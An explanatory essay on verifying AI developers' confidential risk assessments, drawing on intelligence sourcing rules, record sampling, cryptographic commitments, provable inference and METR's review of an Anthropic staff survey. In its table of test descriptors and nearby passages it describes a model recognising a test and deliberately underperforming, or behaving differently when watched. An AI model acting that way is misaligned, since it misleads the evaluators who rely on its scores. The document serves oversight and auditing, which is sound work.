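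Lab L could do the same with a numbered master copy and a file of every version it sent out, including the regulator's summary. A full-access reviewer would then check that the lab marked each cut and changed nothing else. METR did a similar check in October 2025, when it had both the redacted and unredacted texts, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. Public readers therefore know that the unmarked passages are the ones METR read.

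The lab must also keep evidence that would otherwise disappear. ICD 206 requires agencies to preserve a record of sources such as phone calls, chat sessions and changeable web pages for at least a year. If an analysis has a stated time horizon, they keep the records for that long or for five years, whichever is shorter. Lab L has plenty of similar material, such as dashboards that update daily and chat messages about how well M works. But under the time-horizon rule, the lab could discard its records after six months, just when someone would want to compare the forecast with the outcome. California's five years would be a better minimum.

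### A list of everything the lab ran

The reviewer next needs a list of every evaluation of M, including those the lab abandoned. It should give each one's date, model version, person in charge, settings and result, and say whether the report uses it. The same model can score very differently with better tools or more time, so a lab that wants a low score can get one by giving M a poor setup. Repeated runs of one benchmark should therefore have separate entries.

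A lab may have a good reason to abandon an evaluation, such as a bug in the scoring program or the possibility that M saw the answers in training. The inventory should record why each evaluation was abandoned, and the reviewer should look for a pattern. If Lab L dropped ten evaluations because of bugs, and nine of them had suggested that M was speeding up research, the lab may have looked for bugs only when it disliked the result. An entry made before the evaluation started is better evidence than one made afterward, which is why medical researchers register their trials in advance.

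### Sampling the records

The inventory will lead to a large number of underlying records, probably too many to read. Say that Lab L has 300 of them, among them benchmark transcripts, survey answers and extracts from the usage logs, and that the lab has misdescribed 15. The reviewer picks 59 at random and compares each with the lab's description. The probability of missing all 15 is

(285/300) × (284/299) × … × (227/242) ≈ 0.034

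The first fraction is the chance that the first record drawn is accurate, the second is the chance that the next one is too, and so on for 59 draws. After reading a fifth of the material, the reviewer therefore has about a 97% chance of finding at least one misdescribed record.

The number 59 comes from a standard calculation for very large sets of records. If 5% of the records are wrong, 59 is the smallest sample with at least a 95% chance of including one of them (0.95^59 is about 0.048). Lab L's reviewer has a slightly higher chance of catching a wrong record because the set is small and no record is drawn twice.

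Sampling is much less likely to catch a few important errors. If the lab misdescribed only three records, the same sample would find at least one of them about 48% of the time. With only one misdescribed record, the chance drops to 20%, and that record could be the log extract for the team that relies on M most. So the reviewer should read every record on which the conclusion depends and sample the rest.

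The lab also has to fix the list before the reviewer draws the sample, and must not be able to predict the draw. Otherwise it could tidy up the chosen records in advance. When the reviewer finds an error, they should check whether it makes M look slower or faster. Careless mistakes will usually include some of each, so if five mistakes all make M look slow, the reviewer has reason to read the other 241 records.

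These checks fail if the inventory is incomplete. If Lab L leaves the 15 troublesome records off the list, 285 accurate ones remain. A reviewer will find nothing wrong in a sample of 59, or even by checking all 285. The chance of detection falls from 97% to zero, and the reviewer may report a perfect result.

Financial auditors deal with this by working in the opposite direction. To look for sales that a company failed to record, an auditor can start with shipping documents from the warehouse and search for each one in the accounts. At Lab L, the software that assigns jobs to computer chips keeps its own log, which can serve the same purpose as the shipping documents. The reviewer could draw 59 evaluation jobs at random from that log and look for each one in the inventory. If 5% of the jobs are missing from the inventory, the sample will include at least one of them at least 95% of the time.

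Staff could still hide an evaluation from this check by labeling it as a training run or by using rented chips that do not appear in the log. The reviewer can compare the log with the lab's cloud bills, but cannot cross-check records indefinitely. Still, each extra set of records makes concealment harder, because more people have to take part in it.

### Asking people separately

Employees may remember evaluations that are missing from the records. In the October 2025 review, METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to the assurance checklist. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published the review, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

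One interview is weak evidence that nothing was withheld. If a tenth of the relevant staff know about a missing evaluation, a randomly chosen interviewee has a 10% chance of being one of them. Ten interviewees would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of including someone who knows, though that person would still have to mention it. Staff who volunteer for interviews may also be less worried about the company than colleagues who don't.

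Lab L's reviewer should ask each engineer separately which evaluations of M they ran or heard about, and what happened to those evaluations, because people in a group tend to settle on one account. If three engineers independently describe an evaluation that isn't in the inventory, the lab has to explain why it's missing.

METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's checklist answers. Other labs should do the same, since it takes little effort. An employee who has seen a result that contradicts an answer may recognize the error, but a reviewer can't know which of several thousand employees to ask.

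### Protected channels for staff who disagree

An employee who spots a wrong answer needs a safe place to report it. US intelligence analysts can go to the analytic ombuds, who can counsel them, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries. Under ICD 203, the ombuds operates independently and holds no other post in the director's office.

Analysts at other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first, but they may go straight to the ombuds if they believe those procedures would not keep their complaint confidential. The ombuds's own promise of confidentiality does not cover significant misconduct or violations of law or ethics, so it would not cover an analyst's admission of helping to falsify a report.

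The office has produced unwelcome findings. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, then the ombuds, sent the Senate Intelligence Committee a report on how the agencies had analyzed foreign threats to the 2020 election. Zulauf concluded that political concerns had delayed or distorted some of the analysis, and found that some China analysts seemed reluctant to bring their work forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies. But the report came two months after the vote. An ombuds at Lab L would need to work faster, because a complaint about the forecast is most useful before the lab decides how to use M.

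A lab's ombuds should report to the board, since the chief executive may have signed the risk assessment. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous internal channel, to send anyone who uses it monthly updates, and to brief directors on the disclosures every quarter. But the required channel covers only specific and substantial dangers and violations of the act. An engineer's complaint that the report left out an unfavorable benchmark result might not qualify, so Lab L should extend the channel to complaints about evidence and reasoning.

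Reviewers should also ask what reports have come through the whistleblowing channel. METR asked Anthropic this in 2025, and Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its scaling policy related to sabotage risks. This may mean that nobody saw a problem or that nobody trusted the channel. The total number of complaints on all subjects would help distinguish the two, because thirty complaints a year about other matters, for example, would show that people use the channel.

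### Sealing a document with a fingerprint

Cryptography can prevent a lab from quietly rewriting its records later, although it cannot show that a sealed document was true in the first place. The basic method is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

1. Lab L saves the confidential report as a file and adds a long random number to it.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public formula such as SHA-256 that turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one.
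3. It publishes the string, or fingerprint, in a place where it cannot alter it later, such as a regulator's website, and locks the file away.
4. A year later, a reviewer receives the file with its random number, runs the same formula on a laptop, and compares the result with the published fingerprint.

If the two strings match, the file has not changed since the lab published the fingerprint, because nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the report. The random number protects short documents, because without it anyone could work out a one-line forecast by hashing "very unlikely", "unlikely" and so on until one matched.

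A lab can also seal many records at once. It makes a fingerprint of each of the 300 records, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one remains, which it publishes. Later it can prove that a single record was in the original set by revealing that record and about nine other fingerprints, while the other 299 records stay secret. If Lab L publishes the final fingerprint before the reviewer draws the sample of 59, it can't alter any of those records afterward without detection.

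Lab L could cheat by sealing two forecasts on the same day, one that M is very unlikely to double the pace and one that it probably will, then opening only the one that came true six months later. To prevent this, the lab should number its sealed documents, announce how many there are, and agree to open all of them to the reviewer.

### Secure rooms and confidential computing

Someone who reads a document in a locked room has to trust that it is the right document. Britain had this problem with Huawei, a Chinese company whose equipment was in British telephone networks. Staff at a special center examined Huawei's source code under government oversight, but in 2018 the center's oversight board reported that the staff could not be certain it was the code running in the networks. A reviewer who reads Lab L's usage logs in a locked room may likewise be reading an edited copy, unless the lab published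 a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs beforehand.

Confidential computing replaces the room with a protected area inside a computer chip. Lab L's reviewer could write a program that counts how many hours each team used M, run it there on the full logs, and receive the totals without seeing any employee's work. To show that nobody has tampered with the program, the machine measures its software as it starts, and a separate server releases the key to the data only if the measurements match the expected values. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Anthropic published a scheme of this type with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025 and called it an early sketch.

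noze reports that the chipmaker NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 chips guard against. This gap matters more here than it might for a bank that wants to keep out remote hackers, because the lab has a reason to cheat and may own the building where the chips are. Chips in a third party's data center would be safer.

The program will also count whatever logs it receives, even if they are incomplete. noze points out that request logging is off by default on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies use AI models. Lab L's reviewer should therefore ask when logging began and who could turn it off.

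### Proving which model answered

Evaluators have a version of the Huawei problem too. They usually send questions to a model over a network, and can't tell whether the answers come from the model that the lab's own staff use. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve to deal with this. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, and can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The proof shows, without revealing the weights, that they match the fingerprint and produced the answer.

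*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* had already packaged such proofs into certificates that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score on a public test. The obstacle was how long proofs took for large models. FlashProve's developers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one chip.

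This is fast enough for a short test. If Lab L gave M 500 questions of about 1,000 tokens each, including the answers, and M ran at the same speed as Maverick, a single chip would need roughly 80 minutes to produce the proofs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check, so the reviewer would download about 9 gigabytes and check all the proofs in less than two and a half hours. The method is much less practical for everyday use, because producing a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

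FlashProve cannot yet handle long programming tasks, which are the benchmarks that matter most for the forecast about M. It is limited to 1,024 tokens per request, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), while an agent working on a programming task can use hundreds of thousands. The agent also runs code and reads files. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) noted earlier in the year that existing proofs covered only one computation by the model, so a dishonest provider could invent the results that tools return to the model.

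FlashProve is also unfinished. The team wrote computer-checked proofs of the system's main security guarantees, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the proofs and the running code match. Сизов reports that no lab, including Anthropic, plans to deploy the system.

A finished version would still let the lab choose which weights to commit to. Lab L could publish the fingerprint of a weaker version of M and prove that this version scored badly. To rule that out, the reviewer would need proofs for a random sample of the answers that M gives to the lab's own researchers. The lab could also supply valid proofs for its one reassuring benchmark series and omit the other eleven, so the reviewer would still need the inventory.

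## Tracing each claim to its evidence

With a complete list of what Lab L ran, the reviewer can ask which items support each claim in the report. The answer is often unclear. A sentence such as "staff do not expect M to double the pace of research" might be based on the survey of 20 people or on a conversation over lunch, and a reader can't judge it without knowing which.

US intelligence analysts have had written rules for this since October 2007, when ODNI issued the first version of ICD 206, the sourcing directive.

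### How analysts cite secret sources

Under the directive, analysts add a numbered endnote, called a source reference citation, wherever they name a source or a judgment or level of confidence depends on one. The endnote lists who produced the information, the date, and a unique identifier for the document. Analysts should cite the most original version they can use.

An episode before the Iraq war shows that a citation helps only if somebody checks the original source. The CIA had reports from a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger. The US embassy in Rome received copies of the documents behind those reports in October 2002, but for months nobody at the CIA examined them properly. When UN nuclear inspectors eventually saw the documents, they recognized them at once as forgeries. One mentioned "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", a date that fell on a Friday.

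Analysts may list background reading separately, but they may not add items just to show how much they read. AI developers could use the same rule, since a long table of benchmarks can make a conclusion look well supported when it depends on only one benchmark.

A source descriptor is a short note on what makes a source more or less credible. It can cover the source's motives, expertise and access to the facts, the age of the information, whether anyone has validated the source, and the chance of deception. For intelligence reports, analysts take the descriptor from the original document and must disclose and explain any substantial change. Otherwise, a caveat could weaken each time someone copied it.

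A source summary statement describes the evidence as a whole, including which sources matter most and where they agree or conflict. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them.

For its staff survey, Lab L might write:

- **Citation:** "Staff survey on M, record E2, research operations team, September."
- **Descriptor:** "20 of 32 invited staff replied. All of them own shares in the lab."
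- **Summary statement:** "Our judgment depends mainly on the survey. The benchmark results point the same way, but most respondents had seen them before they answered."

A reader could never work out the information in the last sentence alone. Without it, the survey and the benchmarks look like two independent reasons to believe the forecast.

### Hiding a source without losing it

A citation can itself reveal a secret. For example, a report's title might show that the report came from an intercepted phone call. The analyst can then leave out the title, as long as the endnote still lets an authorized reader find the report in a suitably secure system. The endnote can even consist of only the agencies' standard identifier, because that identifier is unclassified. A reader without access then learns only that a source exists.

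Lab L could do this easily. Its regulator would see "record E3, internal usage data, full-access reviewers only", and a full-access reviewer would use the same number to retrieve the logs. The number should be arbitrary, because a descriptive file name can reveal what a lab is working on.

Identifiers also help when a source turns out to be unreliable. If Lab L discovers that M saw a benchmark's answers during training, it can search for the record number of that benchmark's results and find every claim that needs correcting.

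The directive helps the public much less. Agencies may adjust the sourcing in a version for less trusted officials, but they remove it altogether before publication. This makes sense for spies, because a phrase like "an engineer at the plant" could get someone killed. Lab L's sources are mostly tests and spreadsheets, and publishing how many people answered a survey would reveal little. The lab has better reasons to withhold dangerous biology questions, details of training methods, or answers from a team so small that colleagues could identify a dissenter. It should leave those entries blank in its public version and publish the others.

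### What a weak description cost in Iraq

In the 2002 estimate, the US agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed biological weapons, largely because they believed it had mobile laboratories for making them. Almost all the evidence for the laboratories came from Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom German intelligence controlled. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the CIA never had access to him, and the Defense Intelligence Agency passed on almost 100 reports of what he said.

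The estimate described Curveball as "an Iraqi defector deemed credible". The presidential commission concluded that the agencies apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible. An ordinary reader would have taken "credible" to mean that he was reliable.

They knew of several reasons to doubt him. The part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that distributed his reports had not tried to validate him, because it thought that was the analysts' job. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it was not convinced he was wholly reliable and that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool them.

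An honest descriptor could have been short: "The source is an Iraqi engineer reporting through a foreign service that refuses us access to him. No US agency has validated him. A second service doubts his reliability, and imagery contradicts part of his account." Policymakers might still have believed Curveball, as the commission acknowledged, but they would have known the risk.

The estimate also cited "multiple sensitive sources" for its claim about the laboratories. This was true in a sense, but the other sources had supplied only one report each, and one of them was a known fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but never recalled his report, so analysts used it again.

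A source summary statement might have helped even inside the CIA. The head of the division that dealt with the German service told the commission that a German representative warned at a lunch in the fall of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division head passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", assuming that the agencies had plenty of other evidence. A one-sentence summary showing that nearly all the evidence came from Curveball would have corrected that assumption.

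The CIA could not examine the original evidence either. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, recounts that the German service refused to certify Curveball's information or release the transcripts of its conversations with him. The CIA formally declared his reporting a fabrication in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

A rule requiring descriptors might not have prevented all this, since the analysts who would have written Curveball's descriptor had already explained the warnings away. But it's harder to mislead readers with facts than with a word like "credible". When Lab L calls a test "rigorous" or a survey "representative", the reviewer should ask the lab to replace the adjective with the facts that led the writers to choose it.

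### Describing evidence about a model

ODNI lists similar descriptor factors in its analytic standards, and most of them have a close equivalent for AI tests.

| Factor for an intelligence source | Question about an AI test | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who ran the test, and on which version of the model? | An early version may be weaker than the one in use |
| Technical elements of collection | How hard did the testers try to draw out the ability? | Better instructions or tools can raise the score |
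| Denial and deception | Could the model have recognized the test? | It may have behaved differently from usual |
| Accuracy and completeness | How many tasks or people were there, and what is missing? | Small or partial samples can mislead |
| Age | What has changed since the test? | Models and the ways people use them change quickly |
| Motivation and bias | Who wrote the test, and what result would suit them? | Doubtful choices may all favor one side |
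| Validation | Has anyone outside the team checked the grading? | Grading errors can look like changes in ability |

A low score needs a more detailed descriptor than a high one, because a poor setup would lower the score, and so would the model recognizing the test and deliberately doing badly. The model can't fake a high score in the same way, although it could get one by having seen the answers or by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

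The lab may not be able to tell whether M recognized the test. It could read M's written reasoning for signs of this and report how often it found them, though M might recognize a test without writing that down. If nobody looked, "not checked" is an acceptable entry and more useful than no entry.

A risk assessment can become outdated within a few months. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in its August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

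### Reporting standards for AI tests

Evaluators have begun to write down what a good description of a test should contain. The most detailed standard for tests of dangerous abilities is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which covers chemical and biological benchmarks. It sets out 28 criteria, developed with input from 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria cover how a test relates to a particular threat, how its makers built and graded it, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model scored and how people or other models compare, and how the company interpreted the results.

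The criteria are specific enough to make vague answers difficult. A company must give the number of questions, the exact version of the model and a measure of uncertainty. To get full credit on one criterion, it must say which scores would count as evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. Otherwise, a company could see the result first and then decide it was reassuring.

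One of the paper's invented examples shows how much a model's score can depend on the testers' effort. The model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, but reaches 63.7% with extra software to help it work through problems, more generous limits and the best of five attempts. A company could truthfully publish only the first figure, but readers would then underestimate what a determined user could get from the model.

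STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. They think a report that falls short on even one criterion does not give outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny. STREAM measures only how well a test is reported, so a company can get full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test.

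Companies can withhold sensitive details without losing credit if they share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from it in the report. Under the sourcing directive, reports instead include an identifier for readers who can use the same secure systems. Lab L's regulator probably can't use those systems, so a statement from someone who has seen the evidence would be more useful to it, while a reviewer with full access needs the identifier.

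*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three companies' reports with STREAM, notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with national AI safety institutes. It argues that publishing more of these details would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the methods.

Other standards cover different areas. McCaslin and colleagues describe Audit Cards, which record the circumstances of an evaluation, including the testers' computing resources, their access to data and any independent review. They also cite a checklist by Paskov and colleagues that focuses more on how to run a test, including registering the analysis in advance. For Lab L, Audit Cards would work well for recording what the reviewer could examine, but STREAM would be better for the benchmark itself.

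None of these standards quite fits Lab L, because only one of its three pieces of evidence is a benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to tests of AI self-improvement. Judging a staff survey requires other questions, such as who chose the respondents and whether their managers could see the answers, and judging usage logs requires a different set again.

### An evidence register for Lab L

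An evidence register is a list that ties each claim in a risk assessment to described, retrievable evidence without disclosing the content of that evidence. It combines the sourcing directive's identifiers with the detail of STREAM, and it can include evidence of any kind. Lab L's might look like this:

| | E1: benchmark series | E2: staff survey | E3: usage logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim it supports** | M is only slightly better at research tasks than the previous model | Staff do not expect the pace to double within six months | Staff use M for a small part of their research |
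| **Who produced it** | The lab's evaluation team | The managers responsible for M | Automatic logging |
| **Size and gaps** | 60 tasks, one run each | 32 invited, 20 replied, 19 answered the question about pace | Nine of ten research teams |
| **Method** | Two engineers spent three days improving M's instructions and tools | Lowest available answer: "under 30%" | Counts hours of use, not work completed |
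| **Could M have affected the result?** | Not checked whether M recognized the test | Some staff used M to draft their answers | Unlikely |
| **Age** | Seven weeks, on an earlier version of M | Three weeks | Covers the past three months |
| **Importance to the forecast** | Supporting | Main evidence | Supporting |
| **Who can retrieve it** | Full-access reviewer | Full-access reviewer, with names removed | Full-access reviewer, on site |

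Someone reading the summary could find several problems from this table alone. The forecast is "very unlikely", but an employee who thought there was a 25% chance of doubling would have had to choose the lowest answer. The managers who wrote the survey are responsible for M and may want to release it. Twelve people didn't reply, and one respondent skipped the most important question. The logs leave out a team, so the regulator should ask which team it is and how much it uses M.

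The summary reader could also check whether M's improvement over the previous model might be luck. Suppose M solved 30 of the 60 benchmark tasks and the previous model solved 27, a difference of five percentage points. The standard error of M's score is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 60, or about 6.5 points, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 13 points on either side. The five-point gain could easily be luck, though M might also have improved by much more. The regulator should ask for task-by-task results, which would allow a more precise comparison because both models attempted the same tasks.

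A reviewer with full access has to answer the remaining questions. They could read the benchmark transcripts to see whether M gave up early or seemed to notice it was being tested, and ask the lab to rerun some tasks on the current version of M with better tools. They could read the exact wording of the survey and check whether the 12 people who didn't reply use M more than their colleagues. For the logs, they would need figures from the tenth team.

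The reviewer also has to check that the register is accurate, because Lab L wrote the entries, just as the agencies themselves called Curveball "credible". Sampling the records, as in the previous stage, would show whether 20 people replied and whether the engineers spent three days on M's instructions.

A register takes time to write, and a lab could make it needlessly long by listing every document it owns. The sourcing directive warns analysts against exhaustive source lists for this reason. Lab L needs three entries for the forecast about M. If a full risk assessment needs hundreds, the lab should start with the evidence that could change its main conclusions.

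### A survey of 16 people

METR's May 2026 review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) shows what a register could have revealed. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was "very low", because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not close to being able to do all the work involved.

Anthropic's tests no longer provided much support for this claim. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one in-house research suite. On another suite it scored 0.613, just above 0.6, Anthropic's limit for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's measurements of the pace of progress showed no clear acceleration, but the company had low confidence in them.

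METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met this threshold.

The survey was weaker than that sentence suggested. Five of the 16 had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them did not directly answer the question even after the follow-up. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as negative. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because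 it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR pointed out that someone who chose it might think the chance was anywhere from zero to almost 50%. It recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting staff write in any percentage.

METR treated the small sample as a minor issue. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff disagreed with the majority, a random group of 16 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.83^16). A larger survey would have reduced that chance, but a thousand people choosing "under 50%" would still not show that the risk was very low.

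METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. By May it had the results of its own tests of the model, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating any important field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone.

A register would have exposed most of the faults in the survey. An entry listing the first answers, the final answers and any missing ones would have read "11 of 16 at first, 15 after follow-up, one unanswered". Anyone at Anthropic who filled in that entry would have struggled to write that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic had disclosed the five initial answers in a separate document about the model, but not in the section METR reviewed. This case supports STREAM's rule of giving no credit for information that appears only in another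 document.

An entry with the full wording would have shown the lowest answer and the word "modest", which Anthropic had left out of its description of the software improvements. It would also have shown that Anthropic told staff in the survey's introduction that their answers were a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and that the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might have made staff understate what the model could do. Anthropic gave METR the questions privately, so public readers could not have noticed the framing.

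The register would not have shown whether the staff were good judges of the model. METR doubted that they were, partly because experienced programmers in its own 2025 trial took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The register also would not have shown whether the follow-up conversations influenced anyone. METR saw no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it had only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations.

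METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's reasoning rather than its survey. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically well before that point, for example by writing the code and running the experiments while people chose what to study. Even perfect documentation of the survey answers would not have shown that Anthropic had asked its staff the right question.

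## Reading statements of probability and confidence

A reviewer who knows what evidence supports Lab L's forecast still has to find out what the forecast means. "Very unlikely" might mean one chance in five or one in a thousand, and people who use such phrases at work every day often don't notice that they interpret them differently.

In 1951, Sherman Kent, who soon afterward led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, wrote an estimate with his colleagues that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked what the phrase meant. Kent said he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

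Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the phrase "serious possibility" in the estimate. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. In a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent told this story and proposed a fixed meaning for each term. "Probable", for instance, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", resisted such definitions.

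### Two official scales

US analysts now have such a scale. ODNI's 2015 analytic standards require anyone who expresses a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms, shown in the first two columns below. British analysts use a "probability yardstick" from the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. It also has seven steps, but they don't match the American ones exactly.

| US term | US alternative | US range | Nearest UK term | UK range |
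|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
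| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The American bands share endpoints, so an estimate of exactly 20% could be "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, which separate neighboring terms but leave no term for a 22% chance. The British also kept "realistic possibility", a phrase much like the one that caused Kent's trouble. A minister who hears it used about an attack might not realize that the analysts think the attack is nearly as likely as not.

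Lab L's phrase is not on the British scale. On the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), it means a chance of less than 10%. A reviewer should therefore ask which scale the lab's writers used. If they used none, the reviewer can ask each of them separately for a number, as Kent did.

If the writers followed ICD 203, "very unlikely" means they think there is a 5–20% chance that M will double the pace of research within six months. If better security would cost $10 million and save $100 million in the event of a doubling, it is worth buying when the chance is above 10%, so knowing only that a doubling is "very unlikely" doesn't settle whether the board should buy it. The range widens if the lab repeats the forecast. Over six consecutive half-years, with the same chance each time, the probability of at least one doubling would be about 26% at the bottom of the band (1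 − 0.95^6) and about 74% at the top (1 − 0.8^6).

AI developers also use terms that are on neither scale. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic called one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and gave four supporting claims. Two use "unlikely" and two use "somewhat unlikely", which could mean anything from 25% to 45%.

Four weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose each claim alone would lower a reader's estimate of the chance of misalignment from 50% to 30%, which multiplies the odds by 3/7. If the four claims rest on entirely separate evidence, they multiply the odds by (3/7)^4 and lower the chance to about 3%. If they all rest on the same evidence, the chance stays at 30%. "Very unlikely" lies between these figures and may well be fair, but a reader can't check it without knowing how much the evidence for the claims overlaps.

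### Whether readers follow the scale

A scale works only if readers interpret its terms as the writers intended. Psychologists have tested this several times, and their results suggest that putting the table in an appendix is not enough to ensure it.

David Budescu and colleagues (2014) ran a large study of the IPCC's scale of probability terms, in which volunteers in 24 countries read sentences from the panel's reports in 17 languages. Some could consult the panel's table of definitions, while others saw the numerical range printed in each sentence. People tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, taking "very likely" to mean something less likely and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. They also disagreed with one another about what the terms meant. Printing the range in the sentence reduced both problems.

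In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American ICD 203 scale on 924 people online. One group read statements with the range in brackets, such as "very unlikely (05–20%)". Another group could click to open the full table, a third group saw the range when they moved the mouse over the term, and a control group got no help. On average, 32% of the control group's interpretations matched the scale, compared with 66% for the group that saw the brackets. The link and the pop-up did not help substantially.

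A public risk report that defines its probability terms on page 9 is much like one that links to the definitions, because readers must look elsewhere to learn what a term means. The lab should give the range beside the term every time, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", though even then about a third of readers' interpretations may be wrong.

Numbers alone might work just as well as numbers with words. David Mandel and Daniel Irwin (2021) compared words, numbers, and words with numbers in an experiment with 1,202 people. Both formats with numbers beat words alone, and adding words to the numbers gave no further advantage. The participants were members of the public, and a regulator who reads risk assessments for a living might do better with words. But Kent's board showed that intelligence professionals can have trouble with them too.

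Another option is to fit the scale to its readers. Emily Ho, Budescu, Mandeep Dhami and Mandel (2015) asked intelligence analysts which numbers they associated with each term, and built a scale from the answers. This scale matched other analysts' understanding of the terms more closely than the official scales did. A lab that insists on using words instead of numbers could do this cheaply by surveying a sample of its own staff and its regulator's staff before writing the report.

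### What rounding loses

Defenders of broad bands can argue that they lose no useful information, because nobody can tell a 6% chance from a 12% chance in world politics. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) tested this with 888,328 forecasts, all given as exact percentages, from a geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They rounded the forecasts into a few bands, including those that intelligence analysts use, and scored both versions against what happened.

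Rounding the forecasts into bands consistently made them less accurate. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. So the bands remove at least some real information.

The loss of accuracy on a single forecast is usually modest. If Lab L's analysts have good grounds for a 6% estimate and a reader takes "very unlikely" as 12.5%, the middle of the band, the expected squared error rises roughly 7%, from 0.0564 (0.06 × 0.94) to about 0.0606. The lab could avoid this by publishing 6%. If its analysts disagree, it might prefer to give a range, but it should use their own range, such as "between 4% and 10%". That is more useful than a band that the US government chose for other purposes.

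Friedman's result depends on forecasters who had practiced on many questions and learned the outcomes. Lab L's analysts may not have had that practice, and if they haven't, the difference between their 6% and their 9% may mean very little. The reviewer should still ask for the number, because they can round it later but couldn't recover it from a word such as "unlikely".

### One chance in 10,000

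The bands cause a much bigger problem for catastrophic risks. Suppose Lab L's board will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that M contributes to a catastrophe in the coming year. That is 0.01%, and the lowest American band starts at 1%, so ICD 203 has no term for a risk that meets the board's limit. If the writers choose "almost no chance", anyone who looks up the phrase will conclude that the risk is 100 to 500 times the limit. The British "remote chance" covers both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20, so readers can't tell from it whether the risk is within the limit.

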